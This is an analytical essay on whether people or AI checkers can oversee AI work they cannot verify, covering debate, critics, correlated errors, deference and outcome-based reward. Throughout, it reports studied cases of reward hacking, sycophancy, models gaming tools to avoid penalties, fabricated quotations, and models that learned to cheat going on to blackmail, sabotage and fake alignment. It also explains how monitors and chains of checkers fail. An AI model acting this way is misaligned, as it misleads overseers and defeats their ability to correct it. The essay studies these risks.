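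METR had to make harder tasks because models failed too few of the old ones. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original measure took human contractors eight hours or less. This made the estimates for newer models imprecise, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By March, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks make the estimates more precise but cost more, since someone has to spend days on each one to time it. For many of the long tasks, METR had only an estimate of the human time.

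ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Outsiders therefore know how fast models are improving much better than they know what a given model can do, which a company needs to know when deciding how much unsupervised work to give it.

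METR also tested work that has no answer key. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

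These results are mildly reassuring about human oversight. METR's researchers could tell that the designs weren't good enough, so people were still the better judges of this kind of work in November 2026. Oversight is harder when a model's designs are better than the researchers' own, because a low score might then mean either that the design was bad or that the researchers had missed its point.

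### Managing experts one cannot follow

People already depend on work they can't check. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, and most shareholders couldn't run the company they own. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the principal wants something done and the agent, who knows more about it, does it. Principals manage with second opinions, audits, licences, performance pay, reputations and lawsuits. Agents can still use what only they know to get more than they otherwise would, at the principals' expense. This extra amount is called agency rent.

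In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used research on principal-agent problems to argue against Paul Christiano's account of how AI could go wrong. He said the research gave no reason to expect enormous losses just because agents were much cleverer than their principals. The following year, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined his argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and concluded that the literature offers little evidence either way. Its models rarely pair a weak principal with a far more capable agent, and they usually assume somebody can enforce the contract. Small changes in their assumptions tend to change their results. Sudden takeover stories depend on the agent doing something the principal never knew was possible, and few of the models allow for that.

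Hanson replied that principals are unaware of many things in ordinary working life. He argued that if this caused large losses, economists would have had good reason to include it in their models, so people who think AI is different should build models that show it. He has a point that this work falls to them. But the principal-agent literature describes relationships that had courts, rival experts and the agent's need for a future career, and Cotra's scenario concerns what happens when most of those are missing.

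Deterrence shows how much these supports matter. Suppose an agent gains $g$ by cheating unnoticed and loses $L$ if someone catches it, which happens with probability $p$. Cheating does not pay if

$$pL > (1-p)\,g$$

Tax authorities and ticket inspectors can deter cheating with rare checks because they can punish heavily. If reviewers see only 0.04 per cent of the work and recognise every fault they see, the penalty $L$ has to be about 2,500 times the gain $g$ to deter an agent from cheating. A penalty that large may be possible for an agent that wants to keep working, but it would not deter one that expects its act to put it beyond punishment.

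Magma also has powers that no employer has. It can run the same copy of Alex through the same situation a thousand times with small changes, erase the copy's memory of the test, and read whatever the copy writes while reasoning. But Magma lacks an independent second opinion, and another copy of Alex can't supply one. In human institutions, people can keep control of work they don't understand, largely by having experts with different interests check one another. Whether AI companies can arrange the same thing is a separate question from whether people can check the work themselves.

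### Work that a machine can check

Some work stays easy to check no matter how much of it there is or how clever its author is. The clearest case is mathematics written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. A reader who trusts the kernel has to understand what the theorem states and which assumptions it uses, but doesn't have to follow the proof.

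Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in November 2026. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Someone who read one line a second without a break would need 201 days for the longer version and 21 hours for the shorter one. Nobody had to read either version to know that the theorem was true, because Lean checks proofs automatically. Volume, speed and difficulty therefore don't matter here, at least for checking whether the proof is correct.

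The method is spreading to software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If Alex wrote its code with proofs attached, Magma could require them for everything, and its reviewers could spend their time deciding what the proofs should establish.

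A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Some of the Anthropic proofs, for example, show that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is useful to know, but the library could still do something else its users would object to. Nobody has written down "does not help an AI system take control" in a form that a kernel could check. Ordinary software tests rule out even less. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

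Most of what Cotra expects the copies to do has only a partial check of this kind:

| Work | Cheap check | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether the proof follows | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Software | Tests and proofs of stated properties | Whether those properties cover the ways it could do harm |
| Chip design | Speed, power use, agreement with a specification | Whether the specification leaves room for a hidden weakness |
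| AI research | Benchmark scores | Which questions to pursue, what a result means, whether a safety argument is sound |
| Drug research | Laboratory measurements | Which risks to look for, and whether the evidence justifies wide use |
| Business | Sales, costs, this quarter's profit | Strategy, negotiations, appointments, risks that take years to appear |

When work is hard to check, it is also harder to train a model to do it. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have accelerated as much as progress in mathematics and programming. If so, models will remain weakest for some time at the work people find hardest to check, and reviewers of that work will keep an advantage they have already lost elsewhere. This would give people more time, but a company may let a model make its managers' decisions before the model is better than they are, if the model is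 much cheaper and its results look good.

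## Whether other AI systems can do the checking

One reply is that AI systems can check what people can't. Copying a checker is as easy as copying a worker, so a company could have a model read all 50 million items that its copies produce in a day. This would solve the problems of volume and speed, though it would use computing power that could have run more workers. Work that is difficult to judge is a harder problem, because a checker helps people judge it only if the checker notices faults they would miss and they have good reason to believe it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors.

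*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early experiment in which people used a chat assistant that often made mistakes. They did much better with it than either they or the assistant did alone. The design builds on a 2021 proposal by Cotra. Researchers choose tasks that experts can judge, recruit non-experts, and see whether AI help brings them up to the experts' level. This method works only while some people still know the right answers, so it can't directly test oversight of a model that is better than every expert.

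### Critics, debates and trusted models

In the simplest arrangement, one model does a piece of work, a second model (the critic) points out faults, and a judge, either a person or a third model, decides whether to accept the work. A useful critic gives the judge something to confirm, such as an input that makes a program crash. For this to work, the critic must be better than the judge at telling good work from bad, and the judge must be able to recognise a real fault once the critic points it out. If the critic is rewarded for every objection the judge accepts, it will learn to make convincing objections to good work.

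Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models defend different answers, and a judge picks the winner. Only the winner is rewarded, so each model has an incentive to expose the other's errors. Ideally, the judge doesn't have to understand the whole problem. Suppose the models disagree about whether a 10,000-line program contains a fault. If each exchange halves the part in dispute, 14 exchanges narrow it to a single line, which the judge can read.

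Debate depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, which is not always the case. A dishonest debater might make a long argument that contains an error, and the honest debater might know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the error. Theorists call this the obfuscated argument problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits an earlier protocol with progress on it, and offers a new protocol with guarantees under a stricter standard, in which a debater's best strategy does not depend on what its opponent does. Such proofs describe idealised judges and debaters. They also assume that the debaters are opponents, but two copies of Alex might both gain by misleading the judge.

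A company could instead rely on an older, weaker model that it has good reason to trust, perhaps because the model is not capable enough to plan a deception. This model examines a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it is trusted to examine the next one, and so on. Each model must be able to detect deception by the model it examines, and every check has to succeed, because an untrustworthy model that passes will go on to examine its successors.

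### What critics and debates have achieved

A critic model can help a weaker model judge a stronger one's work, but not always. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had stronger models solve programming and logic problems while weaker models judged whether the solutions were correct. Some judges were given input only from the model that had produced the solution, while others also received a critique. In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where critics were no better than judges at recognising wrong solutions and judges did much less checking of their own once they received a critique. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.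 Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that companies should test whether a judge still checks the work itself after it gets help.

Debate may be more useful during training, when a model has many chances to learn what fools its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model giving the rewards without seeing the correct answers. When the weaker model judged alone, rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse. The trained model had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and it was doing so almost every time by 60 per cent of the way through training.

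The researchers then trained the same model to play a critic as well, with a reward for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge remained accurate for much longer, and the quality of the solutions no longer collapsed:

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

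The difference in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a company that trains a model on work without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. When they made the judge even weaker, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think current models would learn to fool the judge in debate training unless developers restrict what they can write.

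Debate between AI systems can help human judges, but they still make many mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It did not improve when people heard from only one side. The test was hard because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, but guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Groups did better when they voted and the researchers weighted the votes, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall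 could be due to chance.

Style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, padding, fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so rhetoric chosen at random would probably have a smaller effect. However, training by reward also selects for whatever sways the judge, over many more attempts.

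### When the worker is stronger than the checker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap between worker and checker grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the checker has rating $E_G$ in a game and its opponent has rating $E_H$, the checker's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

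A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues had many models play both overseer and overseen in four games, and measured how skill in each role rose with a model's general ability, as rated on a public leaderboard. They used the fitted lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed if the most capable model were rated 400 points above the first trusted checker and the company used the best number of intermediate steps.

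| Game | What the checker has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. None of these success rates would be acceptable for a system that could do great damage.

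Intermediate steps help less than they might seem to. The table below applies the formula to a simplified case in which skill at the game rises point for point with general ability in both roles. The first column shows the checker's advantage over an opponent of equal general ability.

| Checker's advantage | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
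| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Smaller steps make each check easier, but they add more checks that have to succeed. In this example, they help only if the game already favours the checker, and then only a little. Designing tasks in which checking is much easier than deceiving would help far more than adding generations of checkers.

Even a good check becomes risky if a company has to rely on it often. If each new generation has a 95 per cent chance of being properly checked, the chance that ten in a row are is about 60 per cent, and it falls below half after 14. With a new generation every three months, a company would reach that point in three and a half years, or sooner if the growth loop runs faster. This calculation assumes that one failure is enough to lose control for good, and that the checks neither improve nor get harder.

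The estimates are weak evidence about real oversight. The researchers told the models to deceive, and the models may have been poor at it. Many of the backdoors were obvious to people, and more capable models wrote backdoors that were more likely to work but no harder to spot. The wargame measured role-play rather than any ability to escape. How fast each side improves with general ability is more informative than the percentages. The checker improved faster than its opponent in debate, Mafia and the wargame, and more slowly only in backdoor code. This is some reason to hope that oversight gets easier as checkers improve, although Cotra expects writing code to be a large part of what the copies do.

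### Shared mistakes

A second reader is useful because they notice what the first one missed. Copies of one model share their blind spots, so a copy used as a checker may approve the errors that the model being checked is prone to make. A different model trained on similar data with similar methods may have some of the same weaknesses.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a way to measure the problem in software. Researchers find out how often the model that builds the software produces a flaw ($e$), how often the checker misses flaws from other sources ($m$), and how often one of the builder's own flaws gets past the checker ($x$). If the two models fail independently, $x$ should equal $e \times m$, so the ratio

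$$\rho = \frac{x}{e\,m}$$

shows how far they fail together. Suppose the builder puts a flaw into 1 per cent of its outputs, and the checker misses 5 per cent of flaws from elsewhere. If their failures were independent, 500 flawed outputs in every million would get through. If the checker missed 40 per cent of the builder's own flaws, 4,000 would get through and $\rho$ would be 8. A second checker that failed independently of the others and also missed 5 per cent would reduce those 4,000 to 200. A copy of the existing checker might remove almost none.

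Current models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if different companies had made them. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, which would account for a larger share of the errors made by more accurate models.

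Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from each model's accuracy. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The researchers also had nine models judge, from their own knowledge, whether other models' answers were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model, for example, judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often when both took the questions as a multiple-choice test. These results cover only questions with short answers, and the researchers could not establish that similarity causes the bias.

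Panels of AI judges gain little when their members get the same cases wrong. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best of its ten three-judge panels was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best judge alone. Using models from several companies is still sensible, but a company that relies on such a panel should measure how much the models' mistakes overlap rather than assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

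### Shared aims

Research on correlated errors covers unintentional mistakes, while Cotra's scenario involves a model that hides things on purpose. A copy of Alex used as a checker would share any willingness Alex has to deceive people. It could report ordinary bugs accurately for years without reporting work that would help the copies gain control. Planting known faults would show how well the checker finds faults, but this test has the same limit as the staged temptations in Cotra's lab phase.

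Independent checkers would change this considerably. A model with different aims might gain nothing by keeping Alex's secret, and Alex could not safely assume that it would stay silent. Even a small chance of exposure might affect what Alex does. But while Kim and Goel have measures of the mistakes models share, nobody has a comparable measure of shared aims. A company that buys a rival's model as a checker also knows even less about how that model came to behave as it does than it knows about its own.

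An older, weaker model is the most plausible honest checker, since it may lack the ability to deceive, but it is also the most likely to miss what a stronger model has hidden. Machine-checked proofs avoid this tradeoff between trust and competence where they apply, because the program that verifies them has no aims.

### The case that checking will keep pace

People who expect AI-assisted oversight to work assume that checking work is enough easier than doing it that a slightly weaker model can be the checker. They also expect the checkers to improve along with the workers. The gap in capability between one generation of models and the next may also be much smaller than the gap between Alex and a human reviewer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that companies might well develop advanced AI this way, with each generation judging the training of its successor.

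Some evidence suggests that weaker models can improve stronger ones. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller models that had specialised in the task. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above their teachers' 79.2 per cent, and they gained most when their mistakes differed from their teachers'. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that strong models gave better answers after reading a weaker model's critiques, although the worst critiques removed the benefit when the strong model had sixteen attempts at each problem. These results show that a supervisor can be useful without being better at the task, but not that it could catch a model that was trying to mislead it.

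Cotra left advanced forms of debate and similar methods out of the training recipe in her 2022 scenario. She wrote that there was no strong evidence that such supervision could reliably stop models from deceiving their supervisors, and that some risks would remain even if it could. She saw some hope in supervision by models of nearly equal ability, but doubted that there would be much time to develop it. The evidence has improved since then, particularly for debate during training, but most of it still comes from short tasks with known answers, whereas she worried about long projects whose results nobody can easily score.

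Her more recent view is more hopeful than the 2022 story might suggest. In the interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to give AI systems a growing part in their safety work. According to the highlights posted by the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, she is "fundamentally fairly optimistic" about using early systems to control and align the next generation, which would then do the same for the one after. She compared this to police using cars to catch criminals who also have cars. She worried mainly that this might be possible for only a year or so, and that companies under competitive pressure might use their AI labour to make faster progress instead. None of the companies had said what share of that labour they would devote to safety.

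Cotra described a dilemma in which people slow the work if they check everything and hand over power if they don't. If people had to keep doing all the reviewing and management, she said, things could "only go so fast". AI checkers offer a way out, because people can examine the checkers instead of all the work, but only if people can tell whether the checkers are honest. Cotra wanted companies to report how much of their code AI systems had both written and reviewed, since a rising share would show that people were handing over more authority.

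### Deference

Ryan Greenblatt calls the far end of this process deference. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), he uses the word for having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, people rely on the systems for everything and would be in trouble if the systems turned out to be seeking power for themselves. A company that accepts an AI reviewer's verdict on a spelling correction is not deferring in this sense, because it can undo a mistake and the reviewer has no way to exploit the company's trust. Letting the reviewer approve the training of its own successor might be deference, if nobody could judge the decision or contain the result.

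Deference can also be partial. A company might rely on AI systems for research it can't judge while people still make the strategic decisions. Or it might keep safeguards that would stop a clumsy attempt by the AI systems to gain power but not a skilful one. Greenblatt expects companies to defer on particular tasks well before they defer on everything, because companies that avoid deferring will become less and less competitive.

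Greenblatt thinks deferring to AI systems would be justified only if they were not secretly working against people and were good at the job. They would have to pursue people's interests on long, confusing problems where nobody can score the result, and have enough judgement to notice dangers before getting clear feedback. They would also have to remain open to correction by some group of people. He would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, because more capable ones are harder to align and more likely to scheme.

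The first systems would not have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which systems that start out trustworthy and wise enough make their successors more so. He guesses that systems with a good start would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, even if their developer had only a small or moderate lead over others, such as a month. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach, and he would much rather have more time than defer in a hurry.

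That estimate does not apply to Alex. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming by other means, and that the systems don't behave differently because they know they are being tested. Given those assumptions, good behaviour in tests is strong evidence that a system deserves trust. In Cotra's scenario, Magma can't take either assumption for granted, and the obvious way to test them is to use the checkers. But if the checkers are copies of Alex, Magma has to settle whether it can trust Alex before it can believe their reports.

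## What changes when the model is rewarded for outcomes

If people can't judge a copy's decisions and Magma has no checker it can trust, Magma can only reward results that people can observe, such as a factory's profit, a chip's efficiency, or whether the public seems better off. Researchers call this outcome-based reward, as opposed to process-based reward, which depends on how an evaluator judges the steps a model takes.

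### From a factory decision to a reward

Cotra's example is how many widgets a factory in Tulsa, Oklahoma, should make in a quarter. Suppose a copy of Alex chooses 40,000. In the lab phase, an evaluator could read Alex's sales forecast, check what unsold stock would cost to store, and score the decision before anyone acted on it. Later in deployment, the forecast might depend on a material that other copies invented last month and on customers who let AI systems do their buying, so the evaluator can't tell whether 40,000 is sensible. Magma therefore waits until the quarter ends and trains Alex on the factory's profit.

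Profit is a poor measure of one decision, because it also depends on prices, deliveries, advertising and luck. Suppose a well-chosen output adds $d$ to the quarter's profit, while everything else makes profit vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. To see the benefit, someone could compare quarters with and without the better choice. The difference between the two averages reaches twice its standard error when each group contains

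$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

quarters. If $d$ is \$10,000 and $\sigma$ is \$1 million, that means 80,000 quarters in each group. A false entry that adds \$1 million to the accounts would show up with only eight. Training doesn't run significance tests, but it has to learn from equally noisy data. Crude ways of moving the number will therefore tend to stand out long before sound decisions with small effects.

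### Judging the steps or the result

The case for rewarding process is older than Cotra's post. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, compares two ways to train a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on trades, product launches and hires, so it comes to favour actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in advance to a supervisor, who has AI tools to help examine them. People often trust plans because the steps look good in advance. Engineers had no long record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

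Ought worried that any measure of outcomes would eventually give AI systems an incentive to game it. It also pointed out that outcomes are often unavailable for the most important work. For example, it is impractical to wait thirty years to learn whether a policy was wise before training a model on the result.

Later in 2022, DeepMind researchers tested the difference on school mathematics. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained versions of a model with 70 billion weights. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate full solutions that people had written. People then checked the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers:

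| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The two versions look almost equally good to someone who sees only the answers. In one case, the model trained on final answers correctly concluded that a man would use 12 face masks, but its reasoning included the claim that there are two days in a day. The ratings of the reasoning were noisy, so the size of the gap in reasoning quality is uncertain. The gap might also be larger outside mathematics. Bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, but in other work, as Uesato and colleagues note, bad conduct can improve the result. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

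They also give a reason to prefer rewarding process over outcomes, though they did not test it. If an evaluator scores an action on its merits, the action earns no extra reward for its later effects on the accounts or on the evaluator's opinions. Alex could still take actions that have those effects, but training would not favour the actions because of the effects.

In practice, most training falls somewhere between the two, as Alex's does in the lab phase. A simple way to write the mixture is

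$$R = wJ + (1-w)O$$

where $J$ is the evaluators' judgement of what Alex did, $O$ is the measured result, and $w$ is the weight on judgement. Deployment lowers $w$, so the change is one of degree. It can also happen without anyone touching the formula. Uesato and colleagues observe that a person who scores individual steps may really be deferring to their results. An evaluator who no longer understands the Tulsa factory might approve its output plan because last quarter's profit was high, in which case $J$ is mostly $O$ under another name.

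### Two ways to raise a number

A measured result can improve because things have improved, or because only the record has. Suppose a copy has 100 hours to raise the factory's reported profit. It spends $x$ hours on real improvements, which get harder to find, and the rest on changes that only make the accounts look better, such as booking next quarter's sales early. In arbitrary units, let the reward be

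$$R = \underbrace{10\sqrt{x}}_{\text{real improvement}} + \underbrace{(100-x)}_{\text{improvement in the record only}}$$

| Hours of real work | Real improvement | Improvement in the record only | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 64 | 80 | 36 | 116 |
| 25 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The reward is highest at 25 hours of real work, where the factory gets half the possible benefit. Magma sees only the last column, so it would conclude that training had made Alex 25 per cent better. If some copies happen to book sales early and earn more reward, training makes that behaviour more common, even if Alex doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

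Penalties help when evaluators can recognise the behaviour. Suppose they catch a tenth of the false improvements, cancel them and deduct four times their value. An hour spent on the accounts is then worth only 0.5 on average, and the best strategy is to spend all 100 hours on real work. But if there is also a subtler method, worth 0.8 an hour, that evaluators never recognise, the best strategy is to spend only about 39 hours on real work, which produces a real improvement of 62.5. Uesato and colleagues likewise point out that correcting the measure each time someone finds a problem deals with the most noticeable cases of tampering and leaves the rest.

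The two terms diverge in real training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing using an automated score that imitates human preferences. The score kept rising, but performance on outside benchmarks eventually fell. To counter this, they had a language model read the outputs during training and write new penalties for bad habits that the score seemed to encourage. This let training run longer and produced better results, so penalties are worth having even if they cover only the habits the language model notices.

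### Training on what users like

OpenAI had a public failure of this sort in April 2025, with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but users can like advice without knowing whether it is good. OpenAI believed that this reward and the update's other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In the formula above, this would be a fall in $w$.

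The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched anyway, which it later said was the wrong decision. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday.

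The update combined several changes, including some to how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment did not show how much the ratings alone had contributed. The quick rollback is encouraging, but flattery is easy to spot once millions of people are reading the answers, whereas a hidden weakness in a chip design would not draw complaints within days.

By 2026, at least one company was training on live use almost continuously. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, updates its Composer model. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs a set of tests, and releases the new version. In a comparison on live users, the code that Composer wrote was 2.28 per cent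 more likely to stay in the user's project, and users were 3.13 per cent less likely to send a dissatisfied reply.

Composer also learned to avoid losing reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to use a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

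Jackson and colleagues think this sort of cheating is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users want working code and complain when they don't get it. That argument is good when users notice a fault within the hour, which is how soon Composer usually gets feedback. But Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours, after which the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Cursor would then be shifting towards rewarding outcomes, the same shift Cotra expects, simply because the work takes longer.

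### Winning customers, votes and attention

A company that rewards a model for profit may also reward whatever persuades people to buy. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion weights. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou then trained the two small models on the messages that won.

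They used two methods. One trained the model only on the winning messages. The other also trained it to predict the audience's comments on each message. After training with comments, the models usually won slightly more than half of their contests against their earlier selves, and GPT-4o flagged more of their messages as harmful in nine cases out of ten:

| Share of messages flagged | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
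|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

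The evidence is weaker than the paper's headline figures suggest. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation occurred in one model and amounts to about three percentage points. The summary also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Populism and false product claims still increased when El and Zou described the audience by age, income and education instead of biography, but election disinformation did not change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. They did check the sales result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. Real buyers might punish a false claim once the product arrives, but the experiment did not cover that stage.

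El and Zou call their training on comments a process-based method, since the comments show which parts of a message worked. The method did not prevent the harm, because a process-based reward is only as good as the evaluator's grounds for approving each step. The audience commented on what it found persuasive, and nobody checked the claims against the product description.

### When cheating spreads

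False accounts and flattery are limited faults as long as the model otherwise behaves well. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat can change a model's conduct much more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises their finding that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to share their developers' aims.

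Jose and Stastny then reproduced the wider effect in a different model. They gave Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that a correct program would fail. The instructions contained hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end of training. In separate tests, these models scored higher for misconduct unrelated to programming. In one test, a model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour, and in another, it could frame a colleague for breaking securities law.

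Jose and Stastny removed most of the effect by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still cheated, but its scores for other misconduct were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, although there was no measurable benefit in another replication that Jose and Stastny cite. When the model was instead trained beforehand on documents that presented cheating as acceptable, it spoke well of cheating, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models without that preparation. A company therefore can't rely on what a model says about cheating to predict how further training will change it.

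These experiments make cheating unusually easy, test for misconduct in staged situations, and involve training before deployment. They are relevant to Cotra's scenario because rewarding Alex for results in the outside world would give it many more chances to learn that cheating is rewarded, and Magma would be less able to tell when Alex had cheated.

### Stopping training at launch

Magma could stop training Alex at deployment, as Ngo and colleagues assume in their version of the argument. This would prevent changes like the ones Cursor makes every five hours, and testers could study a model that stays the same.

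But a company that freezes each model during deployment usually trains another. The GPT-4o update used ratings from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI relied partly on users' reactions in deciding to release it. Even if each version had been fixed while in use, the rewards from its deployment would still have shaped the next one. Freezing lengthens the feedback loop from hours to months, which gives people more time to notice a problem before the next version makes it worse.

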